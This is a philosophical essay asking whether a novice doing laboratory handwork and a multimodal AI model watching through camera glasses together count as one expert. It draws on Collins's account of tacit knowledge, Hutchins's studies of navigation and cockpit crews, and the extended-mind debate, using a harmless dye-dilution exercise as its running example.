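# Whether an AI model that sees the bench and a novice who does the handwork together count as one expert

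## The question and the ideas it rests on

A multimodal AI model takes in images, video and speech as well as text, so it can follow what someone is doing at a laboratory bench and talk that person through the work. The model cannot do the handwork itself, and the person may contribute little else. Whether the two together have the practical competence of a trained scientist is partly an empirical question about what such pairs produce, and partly a philosophical question about what competence is and what sort of thing can have it. There are at least three ways to describe the arrangement: one expert spread across a person and a machine, a person whose abilities the machine extends, or a learner with a coach.

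In a harmless example, a novice, meaning a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, wears glasses with a small camera in the frame while preparing a series of dilutions of a yellow food dye. The novice uses a micropipette, a hand-held instrument that draws up and releases very small measured volumes of liquid. The camera sends video to a model, which points out problems through an earpiece, such as a bubble in the tip or the wrong tube. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices began with the same exercise, without the camera glasses. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Each participant made 15 samples, and a plate reader measured how much light each sample absorbed, which indicates how much dye it holds.

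A participant succeeded only if the percent error and the coefficient of variation were both 5% or less for every dilution. Percent error is the distance between the reading and the correct value, as a percentage of the correct value. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of repeated samples as a percentage of their average. Suppose the correct reading for one dilution is 0.400. A novice whose repeats read 0.439, 0.440 and 0.441 has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2% but fails because the average is 10% too high. Another novice gets 0.360, 0.400 and 0.440, which average exactly the right value, but fails because the coefficient of variation is 10%. These novices need different help. The first novice's steady error may come from one wrong setting, which a sentence of instruction can correct, while the second's wide scatter suggests handwork that is not yet consistent.

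The exercise is harder than it sounds. Few participants met the 5% standard at first, so on the second day the organisers added a looser 10% milestone to let people move on.

### Tacit knowledge at the bench

The novice lacks, among other things, tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins recalls arriving at the idea separately in the early 1970s, through a study of scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. Learning to build it looked to him more like learning a language than like gathering separate pieces of information, and the builders needed contact with people who already knew how. He later concluded that his early work had treated three kinds of tacit knowledge as one, and he now distinguishes them as relational,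 somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a micropipette's plunger has two stops, one for measuring and one for emptying the tip. A scientist who has used the instrument for ten years may never think to mention this, and a novice who does not know it can get every volume wrong until someone tells them.

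Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body. A novice has to learn by feel how fast to let the pipette's plunger rise and how much resistance to expect, because a written instruction to "pipette gently" doesn't specify how gently. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, compares the experienced researcher's thumb to a guitarist's finger on a string, and reports that students sometimes try 50 times or more before they get it right. A reader with laboratory experience replied under the essay that this is an exaggeration, and that ordinary hand-eye coordination and knowledge of the instrument are enough for the vast majority of solutions. The disagreement matters because, if little of the tacit knowledge is somatic, a model could put most of what the novice lacks into words.

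Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working there. In Collins's example of a master baker, engineers can mechanise much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may acceptably depart from the ideal depends on what a society expects of bread. The dye exercise contains a judgement of this kind, and the novice never makes it. Scientists decided that 5% was good enough, then accepted 10% for the time being when 5% proved too strict for the purpose.

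The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to a person who lacks them, but they differ in whether they can be made explicit. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge but not, as far as anyone can foresee, collective knowledge. Even a complete description of a bodily skill, however, can fail to give someone the skill. An engineer could specify the plunger's speed and force well enough to build a pipetting machine, but a novice who memorised the specification would still have an unsteady hand. A model might therefore be able to describe a bodily skill very well and have no way to pass it on.

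### Talking about a practice and doing it

A second pair of ideas concerns people who can talk about a field without being able to work in it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace their version to an old argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, was completely fluent. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but argued that computers still could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised.

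This led to what Collins and Evans call the separation principle. A community needs both its practices and its talk to build up an understanding of its world, but an individual member can acquire that understanding through the talk alone. "Understanding" here means what a person can show in conversation. Conversation cannot teach the practice itself. Someone who spent long enough among cyclists could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without learning to ride one.

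Interactional expertise is the ability, acquired through the language of a field's practitioners, to talk and judge as they do. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, define contributory expertise as the ability to contribute to an area of practical accomplishment. Contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too, but some people, such as coaches who never played, have only the language and are called "special interactional experts". Collins and colleagues admit that they still cannot say where talk ends and practice begins in a field like literary criticism, but pipetting is clearly practice.

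Two tests support the idea that talk alone can take a person so far. Collins spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, then passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's. The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans also tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find the point at which fluency without experience breaks down, but did not find it. They concede that Sacks wrote about Madeleine for other purposes and is not a reliable source on this point. The strongest form of the idea is that the language of someone who has only talked with practitioners could be indistinguishable from a practitioner's, and Collins and Evans present this as a bold conjecture.

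All of these tests examine speech or writing, and none examines someone in the novice's position, working by hand while an expert talks. The separation principle rules out learning to pipette from conversation alone, but a novice could still pipette well, or learn to, while a fluent adviser talks, because the novice is practising the whole time.

### What sight appears to change

The question matters in practice because analysts have long counted hands-on skill among the barriers to making biological weapons. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) set out the reasoning in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, drawing in part on other scholars' studies of state weapons programmes. Genetic sequences are available online, but researchers learn the skills to use them by working in teams inside institutions, and those skills are much harder to acquire elsewhere. Not everyone expects the barrier to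 last. Jefferson and her colleagues quote the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and her colleagues reply that standard parts change which skills a job needs but don't remove the need for skill. Manufacturers build aeroplanes from well-understood components, for example, but members of the public still cannot build and fly one.

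Against this background, a text-only model seemed to be an expert only in talking about the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could turn such help into laboratory work. The separation principle explains how both could be true. Interactional expertise would produce high scores on questions, but those scores are not evidence of anyone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues likewise say that the biology benchmarks do not capture the hands-on skills and somatic knowledge that a procedure demands.

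Even "expert in talk" may overstate what a language model is. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models draw on written text, while much of what guides scientists at the frontier is spoken within closed groups. Their example is a competently written paper by a physics professor that gravitational-wave physicists recognised as fringe work and ignored. The physicists' reasons included its style and the unfamiliar journal and author. The argument is strongest where knowledge is new and little of it is written down. Diluting a dye is about as settled as laboratory work gets, so the written record should serve a model well there.

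Sight seems to help a model guide a novice in several ways. A text-only model depends on what the novice chooses to report, and novices, as Hong and colleagues observe, may not know what to ask next or how to recognise a wrong answer. Both sides can therefore leave out something important. The expert does not think to mention the plunger's two stops, and the novice does not think to mention pressing past the first one. A model that sees the bench may catch the mistake early, without anyone asking a question. Olvera, who is sceptical about how much AI can do for novices today, accepts that AI systems can give real-time video feedback on laboratory manipulations. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text exchanges, and they name augmented reality, which overlays images on the wearer's view, as one way to provide it. Their trial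 did not test this hypothesis.

Sight most plausibly helps a model gain relational knowledge. The gain in somatic knowledge is less certain, because the camera shows a bubble but not the resistance under the thumb. The case for collective knowledge is harder still to make. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allows that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire the equivalent of primary socialisation, by which he means what small children pick up at home, such as a native language and a moral code. Scientists learn their trade much later, in universities and specialist workplaces. Collins and Thorne note that scientists' talk may transmit more when it takes place around the apparatus. This may not favour a model with a view of the bench, because a camera on a novice's glasses mostly records a novice, so the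 model sees the apparatus without being in the company of experts.

### Three claims that need separating

People who call the novice and the model "an expert" may be making any of three claims.

The performance claim is that the pair gets the results a trained scientist would get. Measurement can settle this if someone specifies the task and the standard. The test has to be repeated, because one successful session is weak evidence that the pair is as reliable as a scientist. If a pair brought each dilution within the limits 95 times in 100, and the errors were independent, it would get all 15 dilutions in a series right less than half the time (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). At 99 times in 100, it would succeed in about 86% of series.

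The bearer claim is that the competence belongs to the pair and to neither member alone. The status claim is that the pair is a contributory expert in Collins's sense, meaning that it can add to a community's work by that community's standards.

The dye exercise shows how the performance claim can be true while the others are false. Suppose that on the first morning the model notices the novice pressing the plunger past the first stop and says so. The novice corrects the habit, practises for a few days, and then passes series after series at the 5% standard. The novice still wears the glasses and the model still comments, but its comments no longer make any difference. The performance claim holds because the pair now matches a trained scientist on this task. The bearer claim fails because the novice would pass just as reliably alone. Suppose instead that the novice keeps losing track of the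 tubes and the model corrects this in every series. The plate readings could be the same, but neither would manage without the other, so there would be a real case for the bearer claim.

The status claim fails in both. Collins and colleagues distinguish making a contribution from being a contributory expert. The driver who delivers a laboratory's heating fuel makes a contribution the scientists cannot do without. So does an outside specialist who solves a set of equations for them to a pre-set formula, without understanding what the result is for. Neither becomes an expert in the laboratory's science by doing this. Making fifteen tubes of dye to a tolerance that other people chose is a contribution of the same kind. A trained scientist could make the tubes too, but could also explain why someone would want that series and when a 10% error would do no harm.

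An abstract by Collins on Cardiff University's *Publications* page describes expertise as the property of groups and adds that its domains can be large or small. One could therefore object that dye dilution can be treated as a very small domain, and the pair as a contributory expert in it. But that status would mean only that the pair can make dilutions, which the performance claim already covers, and it would give no reason to expect anything from the pair at the next bench.

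Which claim matters depends on who is asking and why. An official who asks whether untrained people can now produce what only trained people could produce before needs the performance claim, and doesn't have to settle the philosophical questions. If the official then considers cutting off access to the model, the bearer claim becomes urgent, because a novice who has already absorbed the skill would still have it. The status claim matters when a result looks wrong and someone has to decide whether the fault lies in the tubes, the instrument or the standard.

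## The view that the pair is one system with its own competence

Distributed cognition is the view that a group of people and instruments can be the proper unit that remembers, computes or decides. It rejects the assumption that only individuals can be competent, so the bearer claim sounds less odd on this view. Its best-known advocate, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, studied navigation aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. He argues in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that a group's cognitive properties depend on how its members are organised, so nobody could predict them from knowledge of the members alone. He also thinks that groups sometimes do worse than individuals, and his computer simulations of communicating groups led him to conclude that more communication can do harm.

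Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, adds that researchers should not decide in advance where a cognitive system ends. One person's skin or skull is the right boundary for some questions, but for others it cuts through the interactions that need explaining. Anyone who claims that a novice and a model form one system therefore needs to argue it for the particular case, by looking at how the work gets done.

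### How a navigation team fixes a ship's position

For most of a voyage, one person navigates alone. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins) explains that the work can be too much for one person when a ship enters or leaves port, so a team takes over. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes a team of up to ten people who find the ship's position, usually every three minutes.

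Each cycle begins when a sailor announces over an intercom when to take the sightings. Two others, one on each side of the ship, look through telescopic sights at three landmarks that the team has picked out beforehand. Each sight has a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which keeps track of true north, so a sailor who lines up a lighthouse can read off its bearing, or direction from the ship in degrees. The sailor speaks the number into the intercom, and a recorder on the bridge logs it and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The plotter sets the number on a protractor-like tool, lays the tool on the chart so that its arm passes through the printed lighthouse, and draws a pencil line on which the ship must lie.

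Two of these lines are enough to give a position, which is the point where they cross. The team draws a third as a check. Small errors usually keep the three lines from meeting at one point, so they form a triangle. The larger the triangle, the less the navigator trusts the position.

No one in this process needs to know much at once. The sailor at the sight has to recognise a landmark and read a scale, and may think of the bearing as just three digits. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction but does not have to find the lighthouse on the shore. The chart stores the positions of the landmarks, and the log keeps the numbers after they have been spoken. Some senior members understand the whole procedure, but according to Keller and Bazerman, no one person is aware of everything going on at any moment.

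The tools also replace mental arithmetic. Three minutes is one-twentieth of an hour, and 100 yards is nearly one-twentieth of a nautical mile, so the number of hundreds of yards a ship covers in three minutes equals its speed in knots. A navigator spans the distance between two successive positions with dividers, moves the dividers to a scale, reads 1,500 yards, and drops the last two zeros to get a speed of 15 knots.

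In *Learning to navigate*, Hutchins (1993) describes such results as "joint accomplishments, not attributable to any individual". This is arguably true of any job that people divide up, including moving a piano, so mistakes provide better evidence. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors themselves. Judging only by how often each sailor made mistakes, one would have expected much worse navigation. The low rate of error in the final positions was a property of the team and came from how the members' jobs fitted together.

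The example is limited, though. A trained navigator can fix a ship's position alone in open water, so the team's advantage is doing the job quickly enough near land, whereas extra time would not necessarily help the novice at the bench.

### Two pilots and a set of markers

The cockpit is a closer parallel to the bench because it contains only two people, one of whom has a hand on the controls. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* examines how the crew of an MD-80 airliner prepares to land. As the aircraft slows, the crew has to extend panels that change the shape of the wings, and each wing shape has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to work out and set these speeds.

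About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card that lists the speeds for that weight. This pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials. For an aircraft of 122,000 pounds, the markers go at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. When the needle later approaches a marker, the pilots know to change the wing's shape without needing the number.

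Hutchins writes that the markers "are part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". A pilot who uses them remembers less, and instead judges how close a needle is to a marker. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, because they do not improve anybody's memory.

On the final approach, the pilot who is flying has too much to look at, so the other pilot watches the airspeed and calls out any important departure from the target, such as "five knots fast". The flying pilot hears this and adjusts without having to read the dial. Similarly, at the bench, the model watches the pipette tip and mentions a bubble, and the novice empties the tip and starts again.

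The pilot who is flying could read the dial given a moment, so the call only saves attention. The novice, by contrast, may have looked at the bubble without realising that it mattered. The novice depends on the model more than one pilot depends on the other. That helps the case for treating the pair as a unit, but it also makes it harder for the novice to notice when the model is wrong.

### The argument for the bench pair

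Applied to the dye exercise, the argument for the bearer claim can run as follows.

1. Competence at a task belongs to whatever unit one has to study in order to explain reliable success at it.
2. In the pair, the model perceives faults and diagnoses them, while the novice supplies movement and touch.
3. A loop of correction joins them. What the novice does changes what the camera records, and what the model says changes what the novice does next.
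4. The pair reliably produces dilutions within the limits, and neither member could do so alone with the same equipment.
5. To explain the pair's success, one therefore has to study both members and the loop between them.
6. The competence therefore belongs to the pair.

Much depends on the first premise. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes the psychologist Margaret Wilson's warning that cognition is not distributed just because its causes are. The sun helps to explain how people see, but it is not part of anyone's visual system. The loop in the third premise separates the model from the sun, because the model's advice changes when someone misreads a label and sunlight does not. But a loop is not sufficient either, because two people quarrelling also respond to each other constantly, and nobody concludes that they are one thinker.

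People who disagree about whether the pair is one system have not agreed on which task they mean. Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, argues that a system can be described in terms of distributed cognition only if one thinks of it as performing a task. The pair meets this condition because it has a series of tubes to fill, but whether it counts as one system still depends on the task being considered. A novice and a model may be one system for making accurate dilutions but not for writing labels, which the novice can do unaided.

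The fourth premise assumes the performance claim and also depends on what counts as the same equipment. The novice who keeps losing track of the tubes needs the model to identify the next one. If the novice moves each finished tube to the back row of the rack, the arrangement shows where to continue, much as a speed bug shows when to change the wing. The novice could then do without the model. By Hutchins's reasoning, there would still be a system larger than the novice, but it would consist of the novice and the rack.

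Distributed systems are easy to find, which is more a reason to change the comparison than to reject the approach. A trained scientist also uses racks, labels and a notebook, and would do worse without them. If the novice and the model form a distributed system, so do the scientist and these tools, and the useful question is how the two systems differ.

The second premise is too simple, because the novice also sees the bench and can feel things that the camera cannot record. Hutchins criticized his own early work on similar grounds. In the 2010 chapter, he points out that his first account of the three-minute calculation omits the navigator's hands entirely. He returned to an incident he had filmed in the 1980s, in which a large ship lost its main gyrocompass while entering a narrow channel.

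Without the gyrocompass, the crew had to calculate each true bearing by adding four quantities: the magnetic compass heading, the compass's own error (deviation), the local difference between magnetic and true north, and the bearing of the landmark relative to the ship's heading. The crew left out deviation. Suppose the other three were 225, 14 and 241 degrees. They add up to 480, which gives a bearing of 120 after subtracting a full circle. If the deviation was 3 degrees, the true bearing was 123. For a landmark two nautical miles away, that error shifts the plotted line by about 210 yards at the ship.

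The crew plotted 38 lines in this way before anyone found the mistake. The triangles were large, and the plotter started moving the plotting tool around on the chart to see what would shrink them. Twice he turned it slightly clockwise. As he began to set the third bearing, he drew a sharp breath, stopped, and consulted the table of deviations. He then told the crew to add three to everything, and the triangle shrank. Hutchins proposes that the feeling of those small clockwise turns carried over to the numbers on the tool's scale and gave the plotter the idea of adding a small amount to each bearing. He says the crucial steps of this explanation are speculation.

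If he is right, some diagnosis happens through handling. The plotter held the tool and understood what the lines meant. In the pair, the model has most of the understanding and the novice does all the handling. The model can ask the novice to release the plunger more slowly and report how it feels, which recovers some of what the pair loses by dividing the work. But the novice has to notice the right sensation and describe it, whereas the plotter did not have to tell anyone what he felt.

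### What crews have that a new pair lacks

New navigators in Hutchins's crews start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to plotting as others leave. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that navigators move through these jobs in the same order as the information does. A plotter who receives a strange bearing has usually taken bearings before, and so has a good idea of how a sailor might have got it wrong. They think nobody planned this overlap.

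Overlap also protects a team when someone fails. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, reports that members often help with one another's tasks and that the real division of labour differs greatly from the official one. A new pair has almost none of this flexibility, because the novice cannot take over the diagnosis if the camera fails and the model cannot take the pipette if the novice's hand shakes.

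Training may partly make up for the model's lack of practical experience. The model has never used a pipette, but people have written a great deal about what goes wrong when others do. The troubleshooting scores that METR reported suggest that models can use such writing to recognise the likely cause of a fault in work they have never done. This gives the model's knowledge some overlap with the novice's work, limited to what people have put into words or pictures. The overlap runs in only one direction, because the novice has no corresponding knowledge of how models go wrong.

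The same imbalance affects checking. According to Seifert and Hutchins, catching an error requires access to it, enough knowledge to have an expectation about the correct result, and spare attention. The checker's perspective also affects which errors they notice. The table applies these conditions to the pair.

| | The model checks the novice | The novice checks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has whatever the camera records, but not touch | Hears the advice, but may not learn what prompted it |
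| Knowledge | Has a broad written record to draw on | Has little basis for an expectation |
| Attention | Has no handwork to do | Is busy with the handwork |
| Perspective | Has nearly the novice's own line of sight, but interprets it differently | Can feel the plunger and look outside the frame |

Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who stays out of the calculations and watches for mistakes. The model's position is similar, and a model with no other job is better placed than most crew members to explain what went wrong and how to fix it. Seifert and Hutchins saw sailors respond to an error with only a complaint, sometimes because they were too busy with their own jobs to explain. But an evaluator works alongside other people who also check, while the model is usually the novice's only checker. If a novice makes ten slips in a series and the model catches nine in ten, one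 slip remains on average. A second checker who was equally good, and whose misses were unrelated to the model's, would reduce this to one slip in every ten series. The second checker might also notice bad advice from the model, which novices may miss.

A procedure can provide a check even when the people cannot. With the third line on the chart, for example, anyone can see that a triangle is too large without knowing why. Repeated samples in the dye exercise are a similar but weaker check. On the ship, the same three-degree error in every bearing produced huge triangles, whereas at the bench a steady error leaves the repeated samples in close agreement, so the pair can detect it only if they have a correct value to compare the samples with.

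A new pair does inherit good tools. Generations of navigators shaped the chart and the three-minute rule, and Hutchins regards this accumulation of structure in tools as a cognitive process. Pipettes and tube racks also have a history, and they work as well for a novice as for anyone who knows how to use them. The model's training on what earlier practitioners wrote might count as inherited too. But a cockpit speed card stays in view until the landing, while spoken advice is gone once it is said, even if the novice missed it. A pair that wrote its corrections down or marked them on the rack would keep them in view, much as the cockpit does with its cards.

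A navy can replace its sailors one by one and still have a working team, because the posts, training and routines remain. But a novice and a model have to settle their routine when they first work together, such as when the model should interrupt and whether the novice should repeat an instruction before acting on it. Pilots already have a rule for repeating information. The flying pilot reads the speeds back so that the other pilot can check that they were heard correctly. A novice and a model could adopt the same rule, but putting them together does not ensure that they have.

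### Whether the pair knows anything

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that cognition can be spread across people and instruments but denied that knowledge is spread in the same way. His main example was the Hubble Space Telescope, whose images depend on detectors, computers, satellites and a large staff. Giere (2003) argues in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* that cognitive science needs no notion of distributed knowledge beyond simple collective knowledge, and that the agency in such systems remains ordinary human agency. Vaesen reports a simpler example from Giere's later work. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers quickly, and one may call the combination a cognitive system, but it would defy common sense to say that the combination had forgotten the answer.

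Giere's position is awkward when applied to the novice and the model. The scientists who interpret Hubble's images understand them better than anyone else in that system, but the only person in the pair is the novice, who may understand the work less well than someone reading the model's advice would expect. Giere ties scientific knowledge to knowing that the results come from a reliable process, and a novice could know that after seeing a long record of good plate readings. But the novice might not know why the model asked for a slower release, and on Giere's view the model cannot be the one who knows.

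Vaesen objects that Giere cannot hold both that cognition is distributed and that only people have knowledge. His argument depends on how a system's function is divided among its parts. No single part of a watch keeps time, for example. But if the function of the telescope and its scientists is to produce knowledge, and only a scientist can turn data into knowledge, then one part already performs the function of the whole and the rest only supplies it with data. That leaves an instrument and a person who uses it, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace. Vaesen recommends keeping to individual cognition until someone shows that the distributed account explains more, and he does not conclude that telescopes know things.

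The best reply in the pair's favor is that its function is to produce accurate tubes of dye, not knowledge. Vaesen notes that researchers devised distributed cognition for activities in which thinking guides action, such as navigation, and he doubts only that it extends to abstract science. The model's observations don't fill any tubes, and the novice's movements alone don't fill them to within 5%, so neither part performs the function of the whole. Vaesen's test therefore does not split the pair as it split the telescope. Once the novice has learned to pass alone, the novice performs the whole function, and by the same test the model is no longer part of what makes the dilutions accurate.

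Someone who prefers to attribute cognition to individuals can still describe the pair as two systems that exchange messages. Vaesen would choose that description if it explained just as much, on the principle that a theory shouldn't be changed without need. A description in terms of separate systems seems to explain just as much for the telescope, because the data flow mostly one way and it is obvious where to divide the systems. In the pair, the model's remarks and the novice's movements respond to each other, so an account of either member has to include the other. This favours treating the pair as a unit, but it doesn't make the two-system description false.

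Giere's restriction also matters less than it first appears if competence is only a dependable ability to get a result, because the pair can have that ability whether or not we say it knows or believes anything. Hutchins goes further and applies mental terms literally to groups with their tools, but the claim that the pair has its own competence does not require this. If competence also includes understanding what one is doing, Giere's restriction is a serious problem, because the pair can do what a trained scientist does though no person in it understands the work.

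### What this view supports

Distributed cognition offers no direct evidence for the performance claim. Hutchins explained how crews succeeded at jobs they were visibly doing, whereas the fourth premise of the argument for the pair assumes that the pair succeeds. The approach does suggest where to look for failures. A pair should do comparatively well when faults are visible and a few words can correct them in time, and badly when the fault is in how something feels or in the advice itself.

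The claim that the competence belongs to the pair has real support, provided it specifies a task, a set of tools and a time. The time matters because the novice may later learn to do the task alone, and only a session without the model's advice can show whether they have.

The example of the ship's crew gives little support to the claim that the pair counts as one expert. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew had to change its procedure, and its members knew what a position was for well enough to recognise that the old results were bad. They also belonged to a navy that trained their successors. A pair that only follows a procedure to a 5% limit does nothing comparable. It would come closer to contributory expertise if it found a fault in the procedure, worked out a better one, and could defend the change to the scientists who set the limit.

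## The view that the model extends the novice's own abilities

One can credit the competence to the novice rather than to the pair. On this view, the model is to the novice roughly what a hearing aid is to its wearer. The wearer does the hearing, not a system made up of the wearer and the aid. Likewise, the competence belongs to the novice alone, although the novice's abilities work partly through the model. If this is right, the bearer claim is false even for a novice who cannot manage without the model.

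In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that knowledge someone gains through a piece of technology is still that person's knowledge. He thinks the same can hold when other people contribute, if their contribution has become integrated into the person's own thinking. By this reasoning, a model could extend the novice's abilities even if it talks and diagnoses faults as a colleague would. Palermos, in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, replies in defence of knowledge that is distributed across a group. Which view better fits the novice and the model depends on what integration requires.

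### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape in their minds and about 300 to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the players' thinking. Their reason, now known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of someone's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

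Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Someone physically identical to Otto, but with the wrong address in his notebook, would walk to 51st Street.

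Four features make the example convincing to Clark and Chalmers. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted it earlier, which is why he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers doubt that this feature is necessary. Carter and Czarnecki, in *Extended Knowledge-How*, quote Clark's later version of these features, in which information from the tool "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny".

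If a process in the novice's head had spotted the bubble in the tip, everyone would say the novice had noticed it, so by the parity principle the model's spotting it should also count as the novice's noticing. But if a supervisor at the novice's shoulder had spotted it, most people would credit the supervisor, and the model is at least as much like a supervisor as like a part of the brain. Clark and Chalmers would not rule out either helper, because they care about trust, reliance and accessibility. They allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could play the notebook's role for the other, and that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals.

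### Which conditions the glasses meet

Whether the model is constantly available depends partly on how long the novice has worn the glasses. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook once, and a novice on the first morning is in a similar position. After some weeks of never pipetting without the model, the novice meets this condition at the bench. The novice can still meet it there after taking the glasses off at home, because Clark and Chalmers accept that such reliance may hold only in specific domains. They also tolerate interruptions, since Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep. Frequent failures when the novice needed the glasses would count against them. According to New Scientist, Clark has a related concern about generative AI, that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if, for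 example, a power cut makes those services unavailable.

Access is in one way easier for the novice than for Otto, because the model speaks without being asked and the novice does not have to think of looking anything up. But the novice mostly hears what the model selects, whereas Otto can turn to any page he likes. Slow access may still be enough. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman with a slow connection to her own memory and say that she still believes what she can retrieve, though they would be less sure if she had to struggle for it and got mixed results. The glasses therefore meet this condition if the remarks usually arrive in time to act on them.

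Automatic trust depends on the novice, and most novices will probably give it. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may not check AI output enough because it is fluent and plausible, which increases the risk of automation bias, or undue reliance on an automated system. If the model has been right about bubbles all morning, the novice is likely to accept its comment on the next tube just as readily.

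The glasses do not meet the condition of past endorsement. Otto chose every entry in his notebook, but the novice has never considered most of what the model might say about a dilution. Clark and Chalmers are willing to drop the condition, but doing so makes it hard to limit what counts as a person's beliefs. Carter and Czarnecki cite an objection by the philosopher Robert Rupert that someone who consults a phone book might then count as believing everything in it. By the same reasoning, the novice might count as believing everything the model learned from what people have written about laboratory work.

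Carter and Czarnecki respond with a weaker claim, that a process such as remembering can run partly through a notebook even if the entries are not beliefs. Similarly, the novice could check a pipette tip partly through the glasses without believing everything the model has learned.

A model that kept a record of one novice's work would come closer to Otto's notebook. If the novice admitted to pressing past the plunger's first stop and asked the model to watch for it in later sessions, the novice would have endorsed that information and stored it for future use. In an interview quoted on the website of the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds through more personalised AI. He adds that outside information must be properly integrated with the knowledge in the brain before it counts as part of someone's mind.

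### Whether being connected is enough

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two prominent critics of the extended mind, object that a thing can be coupled to a thinker without being part of the thinker. In their example, a pencil does not think that two plus two is four just because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the model's remark can cause the novice to empty the tip without making the model part of the novice. A friend who shouts a warning can make someone jump, but the friend is not part of that person's reflexes. Adams and Aizawa also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. This second objection is harder to make against a model than against a notebook, because philosophers disagree about whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own.

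Defenders reply that only certain kinds of coupling count. Carter and Czarnecki report a test that Palermos takes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. By this test, two things form a larger system when each continues to affect the other. Otto and his notebook pass because he writes entries, acts on them and then writes new ones. If he just did what a signaller told him at each point, the influence would run one way, and the signaller would not be part of his thinking. The two sides don't need to be alike. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe the inner and outer contributions as different in nature "yet deeply integrated and complementary".

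The model and the novice influence each other even if the novice only follows spoken instructions, because the model sees what the novice does and corrects it. This answers part of the objection. Although the novice resembles the Otto who obeys the signaller, the model is more closely involved than a friend who shouts once. It does not establish that the abilities are the novice's. Mutual influence is evidence of a larger system, but that system could just as well be the pair, as Hutchins would describe it.

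The case for saying that the abilities belong to the novice is stronger when the novice is in control. Tetris players rotate shapes to get information, and a novice can use the camera in a similar way, by holding up a tube they are unsure about, asking the model to look again and deciding what to do about the answer. A novice who does this is using the model to see. If the novice instead waits for each instruction, it would be at least as natural to say that the novice's hands extend the model.

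### From belief to skill

Otto's example concerns a belief, whereas pipetting requires know-how. Some philosophers, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Anti-intellectualists, following Gilbert Ryle, hold that it rests on having an ability. Carter and Czarnecki point out that, if Ryle was right, know-how could extend into tools even if beliefs cannot. They propose a parity principle for skills: an ability that would count as know-how if it were based only in the body also counts as know-how when it is based partly in a tool.

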